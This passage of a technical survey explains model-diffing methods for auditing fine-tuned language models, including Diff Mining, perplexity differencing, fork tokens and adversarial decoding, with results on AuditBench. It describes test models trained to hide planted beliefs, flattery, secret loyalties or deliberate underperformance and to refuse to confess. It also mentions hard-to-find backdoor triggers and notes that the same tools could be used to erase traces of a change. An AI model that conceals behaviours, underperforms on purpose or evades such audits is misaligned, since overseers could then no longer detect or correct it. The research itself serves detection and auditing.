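With a slope of 1.5, for example, the 12% would imply a rate of about 1 in 7,000 for the original and 1 in 32,000 for the copy. A single batch at one value of α is enough to find the slope. It equals the average, over the failed answers, of how quickly each answer becomes more likely as α rises, which can be calculated from the token probabilities.

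Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 and needed only around 1,000 answers labeled as failures or successes. But the line may not stay straight all the way back to the copy. The tester also has to know which failure to count, so the method can measure a difference only after someone has found it.

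### Reading the scores without generating from them

Amplification reveals a token only if it raises the token's score enough for the model to pick it, and the text may become nonsense before that happens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this problem by running both models on existing text. At each position, they subtract the original's logits from the copy's and record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. Their suggested settings, 1,000 passages and 30 positions in each, produce 30,000 lists. The tokens that appear on the most lists indicate what the copy learned.

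They tried this on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate even when it doesn't belong. Those researchers had then trained the copy to hide these beliefs. On ordinary web text, the most frequently raised tokens matched at least a third of the claims. They included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements. Other text brought out other claims. Spanish text, for example, raised the names of colors, which matches a claim about answers in Spanish.

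Someone who has the list of claims can see these matches more easily. An auditor without it could learn from "Kotlin" where to look, but not that the claim concerns one particular feature of the language, and would learn even less from "math" or "Tech". So the tokens are most useful as a starting point for an agent that can question both models. In another experiment by Kocher and colleagues, an agent that received the tokens described the subject of the training better than one that didn't, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the subject.

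Perplexity differencing compares whole passages. A model's perplexity on a passage is the exponential of its average surprisal per token, so it is low when the model gives the passage's tokens high probabilities. The tester has the copy continue about 10,000 three-token openings taken from ordinary text, then ranks the resulting passages by how much lower their perplexity is under the copy than under the original. If the copy gives each token of a slogan a probability of 0.9 and the original gives it 0.01, the perplexities are 1.1 and 100, and the slogan ranks near the top. Ordinary sentences have similar perplexities under both models, so they rank lower.

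The method's developers tested it on 76 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have an unusual behavior. For the vast majority, the top 100 passages included some that revealed the behavior. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one from an unrelated family worked nearly as well as comparing it with the original, which helps an auditor who doesn't have the original.

### The largest disagreement may only be formatting

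It seems natural to look first at the tokens on which two models disagree most. Kempf and colleagues tested this on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran both on the same answers and gave each position the score

KL / (H1 + H2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, and H1 and H2 are the entropies of the predictions, which measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the entropies favors positions where both models are confident but expect different tokens. They called the tokens with the highest scores fork tokens, and sampled 20 short continuations from each model at these points to see where the two would go.

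The models diverged mostly in formatting. At one point where they diverged, one version opened an equation with two dollar signs all 20 times, while the other used a single dollar sign every time. At another, one version wrote headings with number signs and the other used bold text. Kempf and colleagues found no differences more interesting than these this way.

An example shows why differences in layout tend to score highest. Suppose one model opens an equation with two dollar signs 98% of the time and one dollar sign 2% of the time, and the other model does the reverse. This position scores about 19. At another position, fine-tuning has raised the probability of a harmful recommendation from 0.1% to 5%. That makes the recommendation 50 times as likely, but the position scores only about 0.7.

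Counting how often a difference appears in the answers leads to the same problem. Kempf and colleagues also studied a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The table shows three of the differences they found and the share of new prompts on which each appeared. Three language models rated from 1 to 5 how interesting each difference would be to a researcher.

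| What the copy does more than the original | Share of prompts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| States false or unsupported information | 39.1% | 3.33 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 2.67 |

Ranking by frequency puts the harmful advice last. A language model's ratings of what matters put it behind false information, so they don't fully solve the problem either. Someone worried about a particular behavior, such as harmful advice, would do better to read the whole list or write prompts that make that behavior likely.

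Diff Mining also picks up incidental features of the training documents. When Kocher and colleagues sorted one copy's raised tokens into topics, they found its two real subjects, baking and computer code. They also found a topic made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

### Test models that leak

Most of the successes above come from models that researchers altered on purpose, often by training them on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such training affects the model on almost every input. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by predicting text about cakes in every context.

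Researchers compared the internal activations of originals and copies on the first few tokens of random web pages and gave the results to an AI agent. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 copies, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models. But the traces that training left in the activations became much weaker when the training data included one ordinary document for every ten on the subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Diff Mining works better on diluted data, but even its hardest test involved far narrower training than a commercial assistant receives.

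How researchers plant a behavior also affects whether a search finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behavior from documents that describe it and half from conversations that demonstrate it. All received further training not to confess. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behavior 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write openings for the test model to continue as plain text.

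With this tool, the agent succeeded on 83% to 87% of attempts with models trained on documents. The improvement was modest for models trained on conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess.

*AuditBench* has since become a common test for methods that compare a copy with its original. Agents with access to perplexity differencing identified 73% of the behaviors on average, and nearly all of them in document-trained models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) introduces adversarial decoding, which amplifies the logit difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference. This can bring out tokens that the fine-tuned model would normally be very unlikely to produce. The method also works without the original, using a reference model told to behave safely.

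Adversarial decoding matches the results of a white-box method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports that the white-box method succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% with models trained on conversations. A likely reason is that the documents describe the behavior, and the copy can repeat that description. Before they were trained not to confess, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%.

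Perplexity differencing also failed in some cases. The top 100 passages from the Gemma copy contained nothing about gender. The method also missed that some models had been trained to do badly on certain tests on purpose. In one case, it instead revealed a tendency to use double negatives, which the trainers had added as a distraction.

A copy could leak even less than these. If its logits exactly match the original's whenever the trigger is absent, then (after − before) is zero for every token, and increasing α doesn't change that. Diff Mining would find no raised tokens, perplexity differencing would rank every passage equally, and there would be no fork tokens. Only a prompt containing the trigger would reveal the behavior, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such prompts can be practically impossible to find. Someone who wanted to hide a change this well could use the same search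 tools to find and remove the leaks. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers do this themselves by building a test model that has secret knowledge but otherwise behaves as much like its original as possible.
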